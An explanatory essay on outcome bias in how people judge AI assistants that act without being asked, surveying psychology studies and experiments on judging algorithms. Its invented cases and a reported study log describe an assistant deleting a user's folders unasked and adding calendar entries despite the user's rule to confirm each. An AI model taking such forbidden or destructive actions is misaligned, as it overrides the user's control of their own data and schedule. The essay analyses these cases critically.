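# Outcome bias in judging an AI assistant that acts without being asked

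## Judging an unrequested action after its result is known

Outcome bias is the tendency to let a decision's result affect how we rate the decision when the result adds nothing about what the decision maker knew. A doctor who recommends a risky operation seems less wise if the patient dies than if the patient recovers, even though her advice and evidence were the same. Psychologists have mostly studied the effect in people judging other people, but it also matters for AI assistants now that they have begun to act for their users without waiting for an instruction. The user often learns what the assistant did and how it turned out at the same time, and then has to judge whether it did well. Paid raters who score an assistant's behaviour and teams that review incidents are in much the same position.

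### What counts as unrequested

An unrequested action is something an assistant does that the user neither asked for nor plainly implied. Someone who asks for a hotel in Lyon plainly implies that the assistant may compare prices, but not that it should move a dentist's appointment to make room for the trip. The distinction is often less clear, and a reviewer may have to decide whether an action was unrequested before judging it.

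Researchers usually call this behaviour proactive, but they use the word loosely. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, complain that it covers both simple reminders and systems that anticipate a person's goals and act on them. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, define it more tightly as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs "without an explicit request". They also grade how far an assistant goes, from preparing material without presenting it, to suggesting something for the user to review, to executing, which means acting without further confirmation. Judging is hardest after an assistant has executed, because nobody reviewed its choice before it took effect.

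Consumer products of this kind arrived in the autumn of 2026, including OpenAI's dots, assistants introduced in September. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot takes the first two steps without being asked. According to the help page quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the "proactive research" a dot does when nobody is talking to it can read connected sources and save private notes, but cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. The user's Custom Rules partly determine what the dot may do with its findings. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate,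 build, and act* (2026) explains that these rules sort actions into those the dot may take alone, those that need approval and those it may not take at all.

Anthropic previewed Claude Duet in October. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) reproduces, the company says it designed Duet to seek the user's approval for four kinds of action: deleting things, signing documents, paying and sending messages.

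Standing permission to take an action is not a request to take it. A user who ticks a box that lets an assistant change travel bookings has not asked it to make any particular change. A user who writes "if they ever cancel my flight, book me on the next one" has made a request in advance, so an assistant that rebooks the flight after a cancellation is following an instruction.

### A decision and its result

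The result of an action is what happened after it, including anything due to chance. Decision quality is how good the choice was, given the information, odds and stakes at the time. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people keep the two apart. They quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who considered every real decision "a bet" that should be rated by its stakes and odds.

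Expected value is the sum of every possible gain or loss, each multiplied by its probability. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of always-on assistants, is organised around a similar comparison, in which the assistant should step in only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected harm of interrupting. When an assistant works while its user sleeps, interruption matters little, and the main concern is the harm done if the action goes wrong.

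The two cases below and their numbers are invented. In both, the user has given the assistant standing permission for the type of action it takes, so the cases differ only in the odds and the stakes.

**Case A (invented).** During the night, an airline cancels the user's morning flight. The assistant books a seat on another flight without asking. Compared with waiting until the user wakes, booking has a 95% chance of saving 3 hours and a 5% chance of losing 10, because the new route has a tight connection. The expected value is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = +2.35 hours.

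In Case B, an invented example, the user's disk is filling up and the assistant deletes folders the user has never opened, without asking. There is a 70% chance that nobody needs them and the user saves 1 hour of tidying, and a 30% chance that one holds material that takes 20 hours to replace. The expected value is 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 20 = −5.3 hours.

Case A is sound initiative, an unrequested action that was permitted and had positive expected value when the assistant took it. Case B is reckless initiative, an unrequested action that was forbidden or had negative expected value when the assistant took it. Permission and expected value are separate tests, so if the user had told the assistant never to touch travel bookings, the rebooking would have been reckless despite its expected value of +2.35 hours. In a product with Duet's rule about deletion, Case B would fail both tests.

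Each action can work or fail, which makes four combinations.

| | The action worked | The action failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound initiative (Case A)** | Saves 3 hours, 95 times in 100. Result and decision quality agree. | Costs 10 hours, 5 times in 100. **Result and decision quality disagree: good decision, bad result.** |
| **Reckless initiative (Case B)** | Saves 1 hour, 70 times in 100. **Result and decision quality disagree: bad decision, good result.** | Costs 20 hours, 30 times in 100. Result and decision quality agree. |

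Over a hundred such nights, the rebookings would save 285 hours and lose 50, while the deletions would save 70 hours and lose 600. But a reviewer sees only one night, and on most nights the deletion looks fine. A reviewer who approved every action that worked and condemned every one that failed would misjudge Case A 5 times in 100 and Case B 70 times in 100. These figures depend on the invented numbers, but the imbalance is fairly common, because an action with a modest chance of a very large loss usually succeeds.

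Hours of delay are a crude measure of the stakes. Ten hours' delay on the way to a wedding is worse than ten hours' delay on the way home, and a reviewer who thinks so should give the first delay more weight in the calculation. That weight has to be the same whether the action turned out well or badly, because counting the wedding only if the user misses it would be outcome bias.

The same goes for the complaint that the assistant had a better option. It could have held the seat and woken the user, or prepared the booking for approval in the morning, as an assistant does in one of Oh and colleagues' test scenarios. That may be a good criticism of Case A, but if so, it applies equally on the 95 nights when the rebooking works. Baron and Hershey make the general point that an argument about overlooked alternatives is equally true after a good or a bad outcome, though a bad outcome may make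 it more noticeable.

### What the verdict is about

A verdict here is the rating, blame, praise, or thumbs up or down that a person gives the action. One verdict can express several judgments at once. A traveller who presses thumbs down after losing ten hours may mean that the assistant chose badly, or only that the day was awful, and the button does not record which. Baron and Hershey saw the same problem with the word "responsible", which earlier experiments had used. People might reasonably take it to mean how much punishment is fitting, which can properly depend on how severe the outcome was. Baron and Hershey therefore asked their subjects about the quality of the thinking behind the decision.

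People do not always judge an action by its result. Oh and colleagues gave 30 students and professionals, all familiar with AI agents, logs of a simulated week with an assistant. In one log, the user insists on confirming every calendar entry. The assistant asks on Day 2, but on Day 4 it adds a study session and a reminder without asking. The entries are correct and nothing clashes, but this is still reckless initiative because the user had forbidden it, and the good result did not make up for that. Across such logs, average trust dropped by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the assistant went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them. The study is small, and its participants read about the assistant instead of living with it. The breach was also easy to see because the log included the user's instruction, whereas bad odds, as in Case B, are much easier to miss.

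Language models that rate assistants may penalize overstepping less. Oh and colleagues had two models score users' trust in simulated runs. The scores had a correlation of 0.70 with how well the assistant did the work, and the researchers concluded that the model judges were relatively tolerant of overstepping.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know a result to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Baron and Hershey describe how the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He gave people a scenario, told some of them how it had ended, and asked those people to estimate the probability that others would have given that ending without knowing it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave.

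Knowing the result can affect a judge's rating in two ways. It can change the judge's estimate of the odds, which then changes the rating, or it can change the rating directly, without changing that estimate. Suppose the rebooking in Case A fails. One reviewer, showing hindsight bias, says the connection was always going to be a problem, with perhaps a one in three chance of failure. At those odds the expected value would be −1.33 hours, so the low rating follows correctly from a wrong estimate. Another reviewer accepts that the risk was 5% and agrees that the expected value was +2.35 hours, but shows outcome bias by giving a low rating anyway. Writing the 5% into the incident report would correct only the first reviewer's error.

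Hindsight changes whether an action seems worthwhile only if it moves the reviewer's estimate of the risk past the break-even point. The rebooking is worthwhile until the chance of failure passes 3 in 13, about 23%. Deleting the folders is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 21, a little under 5%, so a reviewer who sees the deletion succeed and thinks it was a fair gamble has to believe that a 30% risk was really below 5%. In practice the two biases can act together, and a low rating alone isn't enough to tell which one produced it.

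### Who knew what

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey sort information about possible outcomes and their probabilities by who has it. Actor Information is what only the decision maker knew when deciding, Judge Information is what only the judge knows when evaluating, and Joint Information is what both know at those times. The result of the assistant's action is Judge Information, as is anything else that came out later or that the assistant had no way to learn, such as a colleague's offer to drive the user to the meeting.

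Actor Information causes the difficulty, because a result is evidence about it. Suppose a reviewer does not know the odds in Case A and thinks it equally likely that the assistant faced a 5% or a 50% risk of failure. The rebooking fails. Failure is ten times as likely under the larger risk, so the reviewer should now think there is about a 91% chance that the assistant took the 50% risk. It is then reasonable to rate the assistant lower. An experimenter who saw the rating fall could not tell whether the reviewer was reasoning well or badly.

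A test for outcome bias must therefore leave no Actor Information, meaning relevant facts that the assistant had and the reviewer lacks. If the reviewer knows that the risk was 5% and that the assistant had no other relevant facts, the reviewer can learn nothing more about the choice from the failure, so any remaining drop in the rating is bias. Baron and Hershey met this condition by giving their subjects the probabilities and, in their gambling problems, telling them that the decision maker had no more relevant information than they did. A judge may not believe this assurance. Baron and Hershey concede that this may have happened in their experiments, but they still count the effect as bias unless the judge has a good reason for the disbelief.

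Outside the laboratory, reviewers don't get a complete record of what happened. Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, asked Muse, Meta's personal assistant, to help him sell things on Facebook Marketplace, and it gave out his home address. He said publicly that it had done so without permission. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that he later found he had given permission himself, by choosing "allow always" instead of "allow one time" for a message that included the pickup address. The result was the same, but his verdict changed because the permission, which the assistant had been acting on and he had not realised he had given, became Joint Information.

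A log of the messages, pages and settings available to an assistant can likewise give a reviewer much of the Actor Information. The odds are harder to recover, because the assistant may never have written down a probability. The reviewer then has to estimate one from what the assistant had available, which is hard to do well after learning the result. Where practical, a blind review avoids this problem by having the reviewer judge the decision before learning the result, or without ever learning it. If the reviewer already knows the result, Baron and Hershey suggest reconsidering the decision from the decision maker's point of view at the time.

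### What a fair judge has to answer

1. Did the user ask for this action, or plainly imply it?
2. Did the user's rules and settings, as they stood at that moment, allow it?
3. What did the assistant know when it acted, what could it easily have checked, and does the judge now have all of it?
4. What could have followed, and how likely was each possibility on that information alone?
5. How much would each possibility have mattered to this user, compared with waiting or asking?
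6. Would the verdict be the same if the result had gone the other way?

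## How far a known result shifts the verdict on a decision

Psychologists can test whether people's verdict on a decision depends on how it turned out. They describe the decision with its odds and stakes, write one good and one bad ending, and compare people's ratings. In the oldest and largest of these studies, people judge other people, mostly doctors, patients and gamblers.

### Medical decisions

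In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. A 3 meant the decision was clearly correct and the opposite decision was inexcusable, a 0 meant the two were equally good, and a −3 meant the decision was incorrect and inexcusable.

In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up work he enjoys because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

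Counting only years of life, the operation is the better choice. If everyone who survives surgery has the higher life expectancy, the man can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it. Baron and Hershey chose the 8% figure after a pilot study to make the decision look difficult. The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

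Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The increase was more than a point when a physician chose between two equally good diagnostic tests, but success made almost no difference when a physician ordered a useless test before treating a foot infection (1.15 after a cure, 1.20 without one). Success raised ratings of physicians' decisions by 0.80 points and of patients' decisions by 0.48.

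In 44.3% of the 140 pairs of ratings, the student scored the successful version higher. In 9.3% the student scored the failure higher, and in 46.4% the two scores were equal. But every student rated both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. That probably made the shift smaller than it would be for a user or reviewer who sees only one ending.

A second experiment, with 41 people and a finer scale from −30 to 30, gave similar results for surgery, with average ratings of about 18.5 after success and 13.9 after failure. In another case from the same experiment, the judges made a mistake unrelated to the result. A woman has a 5% chance of a curable cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the probability is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients.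 A positive X-ray would raise the probability only to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%, so it could not change the treatment, and the physician is right to skip it.

The students rated skipping the X-ray at −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. They rated ordering it at 16.8 and 11.2 in the same two cases. The result changed both pairs of ratings, but the students' misjudgement of the test changed them more, and hiding the result would not have corrected that misjudgement.

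### Gambles and the option not taken

Medical decisions are rarely as simple as these, so the students may have suspected that the physician knew something they hadn't been told. In their third experiment, Baron and Hershey gave 40 people monetary gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where there was no further information to know.

In one gamble, a man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which has an expected value of $240. The average rating of his choice to gamble was 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. A negative rating means that the opposite choice would have been better, so the result changed which option the average judge thought he should have taken. Across the four gambles of this type, winning added 9.91 points on the 60-point scale.

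Baron and Hershey also told people what the man would have won from an option he turned down. When he took the certain $200, people rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300, although he received $200 either way. The difference averaged 5.03 points over four such pairs, about half the effect of a result that the decision maker actually experienced. An assistant that sensibly leaves a booking alone might lose credit in the same way if the user later learns that the other flight landed early.

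### Letting the same person decide again

A rating of one decision matters less in practice than what the judge does next. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore asked 29 people to predict each physician's future competence as a decision maker, from 0 (the least competent physician in the United States) to 100 (the most competent). The participants were to imagine that prospective patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor.

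The instructions were meant to rule out any legitimate reason for the result to matter. The physician who made the decision did not carry out the procedure, had no control over who did, and knew nothing relevant that the judges did not. The result still shifted ratings, though less than before, by 2.90 points on the 60-point decision scale and 3.41 points on the 100-point competence scale. People who marked down an unlucky decision also tended to mark down the physician's competence, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two biases.

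The fifth experiment was about delegation, and each person saw only one result. Baron asked 111 members of his class on thinking and decision making to imagine that another student would choose a deck of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20 and a black card nothing. One deck was an ordinary pack with 26 red cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" with unknown proportions of red and black. The student chose one deck for the first draw and the other for the second, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after learning the result, each person said whether they would let the student make two more choices, at prices ranging from being paid $5 to having to pay $5.

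Baron and Hershey designed an experiment in which switching decks was a better choice after losing than after winning. A red card from the mystery deck suggests that it contains more red cards, so a student who starts with that deck and wins should stay with it, while one who loses should switch. The student in the experiment always switched, but the class judged the choice more favorably after a win.

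| What the student did | More willing to delegate | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck first, won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Sixty-seven of the 111 people did not change their answers. When asked directly what they thought of the student as a decision maker, 88 chose "average", and many explained that it was all luck. Yet most of those who did change their answers became more favorable after good luck and less favorable after bad luck. A user deciding whether to let an assistant act alone again faces much the same choice, usually after seeing only one or two results.

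### Larger samples and a worse bet that scored better

Baron and Hershey's samples were small and consisted largely of students, so their estimates are rough. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study, publishing their predictions and rules for excluding participants before collecting data. Each participant read one version, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed.

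The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure, on the original scale from −3 to 3. The outcome changed ratings of physicians more (1.81 after success, 0.45 after failure) than ratings of patients (1.76 and 0.90). Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients. Psychologists conventionally treat a d of 0.8 or more as large.

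On average, people still didn't condemn the decision when the operation failed. The mean score was 1.78 after success, close to "correct, all things considered", and 0.68 after failure, a little short of "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too". People also disagreed more after failure, with some barely reacting to it and others turning sharply against the decision. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.47 after failure and 0.81 after success.

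Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it. Participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they rated anything, which may have made them think the researchers wanted them to use the result. Neither this study nor the original experiment had a group that rated the decision without learning a result, so the 1.10 points could be a bonus for success, a penalty for failure, or some of each.

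Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used a different version of the bypass case in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 people in the United States more than 500 questions to create a dataset for simulating individuals with language models. According to the appendix, the operation's death rate was 8% in the version where it succeeded and 2% in the version where the patient died. Toubia and colleagues acknowledge this difference in the main text.

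By the earlier arithmetic, the operation with a 2% death rate gives the man 14.7 expected years and the one with an 8% death rate gives him 13.8. The better decision still got the lower rating, 0.88 against 1.66. When the same people answered the same question about four weeks later, the averages were 1.04 and 1.64. The language models that Toubia and colleagues set up to imitate the participants showed no significant difference.

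The researchers varied the death rate and the result together, so the data don't show how much each one affected the rating. A lower death rate should, if anything, raise the rating, so the effect of the result alone is probably larger than the 0.78-point gap. Each participant also saw only one of the two death rates. People who read that 2% of patients die had no 8% figure to make that risk look small, and someone reviewing a single action by an assistant also has to judge its risk without a comparison.

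The studies use different scales, so each shift is given as a share of its scale's full range. These shares, and the averages for Baron and Hershey's experiments, are calculated from the published figures.

| Study | Judges | Average after good result | Average after bad result | Shift as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, Experiment 1, medical cases | 20 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 12% |
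| Experiment 2, surgery cases only | 41 | 18.5 | 13.9 | 8% |
| Experiment 3, gambles taken | 40 | 6.3 | −3.6 | 17% |
| Experiment 4, medical cases | 29 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 5% |
| Aiyer and colleagues, bypass case | 692 | 1.78 | 0.68 | 18% |
| Toubia and colleagues, bypass case with unequal risks | 2,058 | 1.66 | 0.88 | 13% |

A shift of 5% to 18% of the scale may not matter for a decision that is plainly good or plainly bad. It matters more for borderline decisions, and most when the verdict has only two values, such as thumbs up or down, because a small shift across the middle of the scale then reverses the verdict.

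### People who reject the result as evidence

In everyday speech a "bad decision" often means one that ended badly, so these participants may have been using a different standard from the researchers. To check, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects in their first experiment whether they ought to take the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven who said no still showed a significant bias. Four of the eight also said they had ignored the result, yet their ratings were 0.43, 0.29, 1.43 and 0.71 points higher after success than after failure.

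Eight people are too few to settle much, so in the fourth experiment the researchers asked everyone in writing whether the result should count, and left out ratings from people who thought it should. The shifts of 2.90 and 3.41 points came from the remaining participants. Many of them admitted afterwards that the result had probably influenced them, and said they hadn't thought about its role until they saw the question.

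The online sample was very different. Aiyer and colleagues asked how far people should take the outcome into account, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), and the average in every group was above 4. Only 44 participants answered 1 or 2. Those 44 rated the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure, a d of 0.64, so they showed the bias too, though with so few people the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large. (In its section on limitations, the paper describes these 44 as thinking that outcomes are important, which is the reverse of how they answered.)

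Some of the others may have misread the question. A person who thinks a good doctor weighs the possible outcomes could answer "definitely yes" without meaning that the actual outcome should count. They also answered after learning how the operation had gone, and people who had read about a success thought outcomes slightly more important than people who had read about a failure (4.44 against 4.20). Even so, the wide gap between the two samples suggests that students at one university are a poor guide to what most people believe about judging decisions. Many users who mark an assistant down for bad luck may think this is the right way to judge it.

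### Experts and real money

Professional reviewers might do better, since they know what good practice looks like. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 real cases that had gone wrong. The researchers also wrote a twin of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw a mixture of originals and twins.

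Reviewers rated care appropriate 31 percentage points less often when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and 28 points more often when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. Such judgments also mattered outside the experiment. According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the closed claims study that supplied the cases began in 1985 and relied on independent reviewers to assess how far substandard care had contributed.

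This is weaker evidence of bias in the strict sense than the roulette gambles, because a case summary leaves out some Actor Information. A reviewer might reasonably suspect that a permanent injury followed a longer delay or a worse lapse than the summary mentions. But a shift of around 30 points is hard to explain by sensible inference alone. A team that reviews an assistant's actions from a short incident report would work under similar conditions.

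Outcome bias can persist when people's own money is involved. *Good decision vs. good results* (König-Kersting, Pollmann and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments in which an agent made a risky investment on behalf of another person, the principal. The principal knew exactly which investment strategy the agent had used, and chance decided whether it paid off. Principals' evaluations and the rewards they paid still depended strongly on the outcome.

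The researchers designed their second experiment to remove motives such as generosity after a win, when principals have more money to share. Principals still judged by the result. The effect also persisted when principals told the agent beforehand how much they would like to invest. If this carries over to assistants, an assistant may still be blamed for a bad result even when it followed a preference the user stated in advance.

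Coaches judge their own decisions, which Baron and Hershey did not study, and they do it in public with their jobs at risk. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examined how professional basketball coaches changed strategy after each game. A coach learns almost the same thing about the team from a one-point loss as from a one-point win, yet coaches were more likely to change strategy after a narrow loss. They did so even when the loss was expected and when its cause was beyond the team's control. In *The Blame Game*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Price describes data from over 20,000 games and reports a 17 percent increase in changes to the starting line-up. An earlier version of the paper, by Lefgren and colleagues in 2011, reported the same pattern among professional football coaches.

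The economists estimate from their model that these hasty changes cause a team about one extra loss per season, according to BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again*. Coaches also underreacted to narrow wins in games they should have won easily. A coach may make a visible change after a defeat for reasons other than misjudging the old line-up, such as reassuring the owner. That would weaken the case for a pure error of judgment, though the coach would still be responding to the result.

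### Why the result moves the rating

Hindsight bias cannot easily explain the laboratory findings, because Baron and Hershey told people the odds, and an 80% chance on a fair roulette wheel is hard to revise afterwards. They also discuss an earlier study by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses read about lapses by other nurses, such as leaving a bed rail down. Nurses who learned that a patient had been hurt thought the harm had been more likely and held the colleague more responsible. But among nurses who had read the same result, the two judgments were not significantly correlated.

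Another possibility is that a result makes some arguments easier to notice. A death on the operating table, for example, draws attention to the risk of death. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking people to rate the importance of arguments for and against each decision. After a success, people gave relatively more weight to the arguments in favour, but only when a physician had chosen surgery. This did not happen when the patient had made the choice, or in the X-ray cases, and the researchers could not explain why. In the gambles, it happened for results that occurred but not for results that the man had missed. They concluded that attention is at most a partial explanation.

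The comments that Aiyer and colleagues collected fit this account fairly well. Some participants objected on ethical grounds, typically that the patient, not the physician, should have made the decision. That objection applies equally whether the operation succeeds or fails. Yet among participants who read about a physician's decision, 29 of 175 raised ethical concerns after a failure and 16 of 177 after a success. The numbers are small, but they suggest that complaints about permission, often the most important complaints about an unrequested action, may also depend on the outcome.

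Aiyer and colleagues proposed that results change people's sense of what is normal. Participants who read about a success were more inclined to think most people would have chosen the operation (4.04 against 3.78 on a five-point scale), and this accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome bias. Perceived responsibility and the importance people attached to outcomes did not help explain it. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Participants also rated the decision before answering the question about other people, so some may have reasoned from "this was a good choice" to "most people would make it".

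People may also treat luck as a personal quality. One of Baron and Hershey's participants wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". If luck were a stable trait, it would make sense to prefer the lucky physician or to let the lucky student choose the next deck. The evidence for this explanation is a few remarks and its fit with the delegation results, and Baron and Hershey say their experiments did not test it directly.

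Their main explanation is that judging decisions by results is usually a useful rule, because judges seldom know everything the decision maker knew. People learn the rule early, perhaps partly by seeing others punished when reasonable decisions go wrong, and then apply it even when they have that information. Several participants defended the rule in their written answers. This explanation would account for the bias across medicine, gambling and investment, and for the large majority of online participants who thought that results should count, but neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate it. Such an experiment could vary how much judges know about the decision maker's information and test whether they rely less on the result when they know more, as they should.

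## Whether the shift appears when a machine decided

People may judge decisions by their results because they seldom know everything the decision maker knew. If so, they should judge machines the same way, since a machine's reasons are often harder to see. Most experiments suggest that they do, but the experiments measure different things. Few have participants rate how good the machine's decision was. More often, participants pay someone, rate their trust or assign blame. In one experiment, though, people blamed a robot less when its action did more harm.

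### Paying an agent who used an algorithm

Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain’t blaming you*, extended the investment experiments of König-Kersting and colleagues. An agent investing a principal's money either decides how much to risk or leaves that decision to an algorithm. The principal then rewards or penalises the agent, either before or after learning how the investment turned out. The investment's outcome changed the rewards whether the agent or the algorithm had made the choice.

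The experiment, reported in Ismagilova's doctoral thesis *Human technology interaction* (2023), had 901 online participants in the United Kingdom. The agent could invest none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the principal's 100 points in an asset that gained 250% one time in three and lost everything otherwise. Investing all 100 points returned about 117 points on average, so it was better on average than keeping them, even though the investment usually failed. The principal could raise or cut the agent's pay by up to 50 points.

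The algorithm picked at random from the investments that 50 human agents had chosen in a preliminary session, so its choices were about as good as a person's. This makes the comparison fair, but it provides little evidence about how people treat a system they believe to be an expert.

Principals who did not yet know the result gave the agent 20.6 points on average. Those who knew the investment had succeeded gave 11.8 points more, and those who knew it had failed gave 9.2 points less. Unlike the bypass studies, this design can separate a bonus for success from a penalty for failure, and the two were about equal within the margins of error.

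The figures in the thesis add up to a gap between success and failure of 22.4 points when the algorithm had chosen and 19.7 points when the agent had. Ismagilova concludes that outcome bias does not depend on who made the choice. The data are consistent with that, but by a rough calculation the difference between the two gaps has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The bias clearly persists when an algorithm decides, but it could be somewhat larger or smaller than when the agent does.

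The thesis also suggests that an agent who makes a large investment is safer using the algorithm, because principals punished agents more for large losses when the agents had chosen the investment themselves. There is too little data to support this. When all 100 points were lost, principals took away an average of 17.5 points if the agent had chosen and gave 13.3 if the algorithm had. But when 75 points were lost, they gave 10 points if the agent had chosen and took away 13 if the algorithm had. Only 32 and 41 cases involved investments of these sizes, and each group was further divided by result, timing and who had chosen.

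A questionnaire after the experiment also suggests that the result was driving the judgments. Principals whose investment had failed tended to agree that they would have given more if the agent had made the other choice about using the algorithm. This was true whether or not the agent had used it.

All these payments went to the human agent, and nobody rated the algorithm. People may also have paid more after a success partly because winning made them generous. König-Kersting and colleagues ruled out that motive, but only with human agents. Ismagilova cites two studies from 2022 that come closer to measuring how people judge the machine itself. Formosa, Rogers and colleagues found outcome bias towards both human and AI decision makers who allocated medical resources, and Bankins, Formosa and colleagues found it towards AI decisions about managing staff.

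### Whether the machine shields the person who used it

A user who lets an assistant act may have to answer to someone else, such as a manager or client, for what it does. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports an experiment on this with 149 people at a German university in early 2019. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether to count their own answers or those of a substitute, which was another participant for some and an algorithm for the rest. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. A computer drew one puzzle at random, and if the answer that counted was right, a third person received extra money.

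The third person could raise or lower the decision maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. Before learning what had happened, each third person set four amounts, for success and failure when the decision maker did the work and for success and failure after delegating.

After a failure, participants gave 12.96 units to someone who had relied on the machine and 8.53 to someone who had relied on their own work, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). When the alternative was another person instead of a machine, the corresponding amounts were 8.26 and 7.29, which did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that people can shift blame onto a machine more easily than onto another human.

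That conclusion is weaker than it looks. People who delegated to the machine also received more after a success, 27.00 units against 23.78 for those who used their own work. This 3.2-unit advantage was not significant, but it is close to the 4.4-unit advantage after failure, so participants may have slightly approved of using the machine whatever the outcome. The paper also doesn't directly test whether people who delegated to a machine received more after failure than people who delegated to a person. Based on the published averages and spreads, that difference is 4.7 units with a standard error of about 3.8, so it could easily be due to chance.

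Ismagilova's data show the opposite pattern. After a failed investment, principals gave about 9 points to agents who had used the algorithm and about 14 to those who had chosen for themselves, though this difference was not significant either. Neither experiment gives strong evidence that relying on a machine protects the person who does so.

The result had a large effect on payments in both experiments. The table gives the average payment after each result and the gap between the two averages as a share of the range of possible payments. The figures for Ismagilova's experiment come from adding up regression coefficients, and the gaps and shares are calculated from the published figures.

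| Who made the choice or did the work | After success | After failure | Gap | Gap as share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismagilova, the agent | 33.5 | 13.8 | 19.7 | 20% |
| Ismagilova, the algorithm | 31.4 | 9.0 | 22.4 | 22% |
| *Hiding Behind Machines*, another person | 20.9 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 16% |
| *Hiding Behind Machines*, the machine | 27.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 18% |

The puzzle experiment is a less clean test of outcome bias than the investment experiment. A wrong answer on a randomly drawn puzzle is weak evidence that the solver made many mistakes, so it is reasonable to think a little less of a person who relied on that solver. In the investment experiment, chance alone decided whether the asset paid off.

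### Choosing whom to trust with money

Users also judge a system when they decide whether to keep using it. A laboratory experiment with 114 students in Germany tested how results affect that choice. In each session, the student who scored best on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager. The others chose ten times whether to invest with this manager or with an algorithm, and saw what both did.

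In every round, the manager and the algorithm each picked either a bond that always paid €3 or a stock that paid €5 or €1. The stock was in a good state, with a 70% chance of the higher payment, or a bad state, with a 30% chance. The state stayed the same for six rounds and nobody knew which it was, so the best strategy was to learn from the payments so far, which the algorithm did correctly.

The researchers divided each payoff into skill and luck. Skill was the expected value of the choice given what anyone could have known at the time, and luck was the rest. The students' next choice between manager and algorithm followed luck in the previous block of six rounds, while skill had no detectable effect. The algorithm earned €0.58 more per block than the managers on average, almost all of it through skill. But when either beat the other in a block, luck was the reason 65% of the time.

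The algorithm's share of investors moved slowly, from 56% at the start to 44% around the middle of the experiment and 63% in the last two blocks. The students did not punish the algorithm significantly more than the manager for bad results. Managers usually made the same choices as the algorithm, so skill varied much less than luck, and an effect of skill would have been harder to detect. Still, the students could see every choice and payment, and they knew the possible payments and their odds. A user who watches an assistant act for a few weeks will usually know less.

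### When people only believe that an AI decided

In the investment experiments, the algorithm and the person could make different choices. In *AI-Based Decision Making* (2026), Esch, Fares and colleagues kept the decision identical and changed only what people believed about who had made it. Students in 39 courses at a German university listed their preferred topics for presentations or projects, and the same matching procedure allocated topics in every course. Some lecturers told their students that an AI had done it. Others said they had done it themselves, after taking a break of two or three minutes to make this believable. In about half the courses, lecturers also told students that the process was fair.

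Afterwards, 329 students rated the fairness of the allocation, their trust in the decision maker, and how satisfied or outraged they felt, on scales from 1 to 5. They also rated how favourable the allocation was for them personally. Average fairness ratings were almost the same for the AI and the lecturer. They were 3.78 for the AI and 3.79 for the lecturer when students had heard that the process was fair, and 3.66 and 3.77 when they had not.

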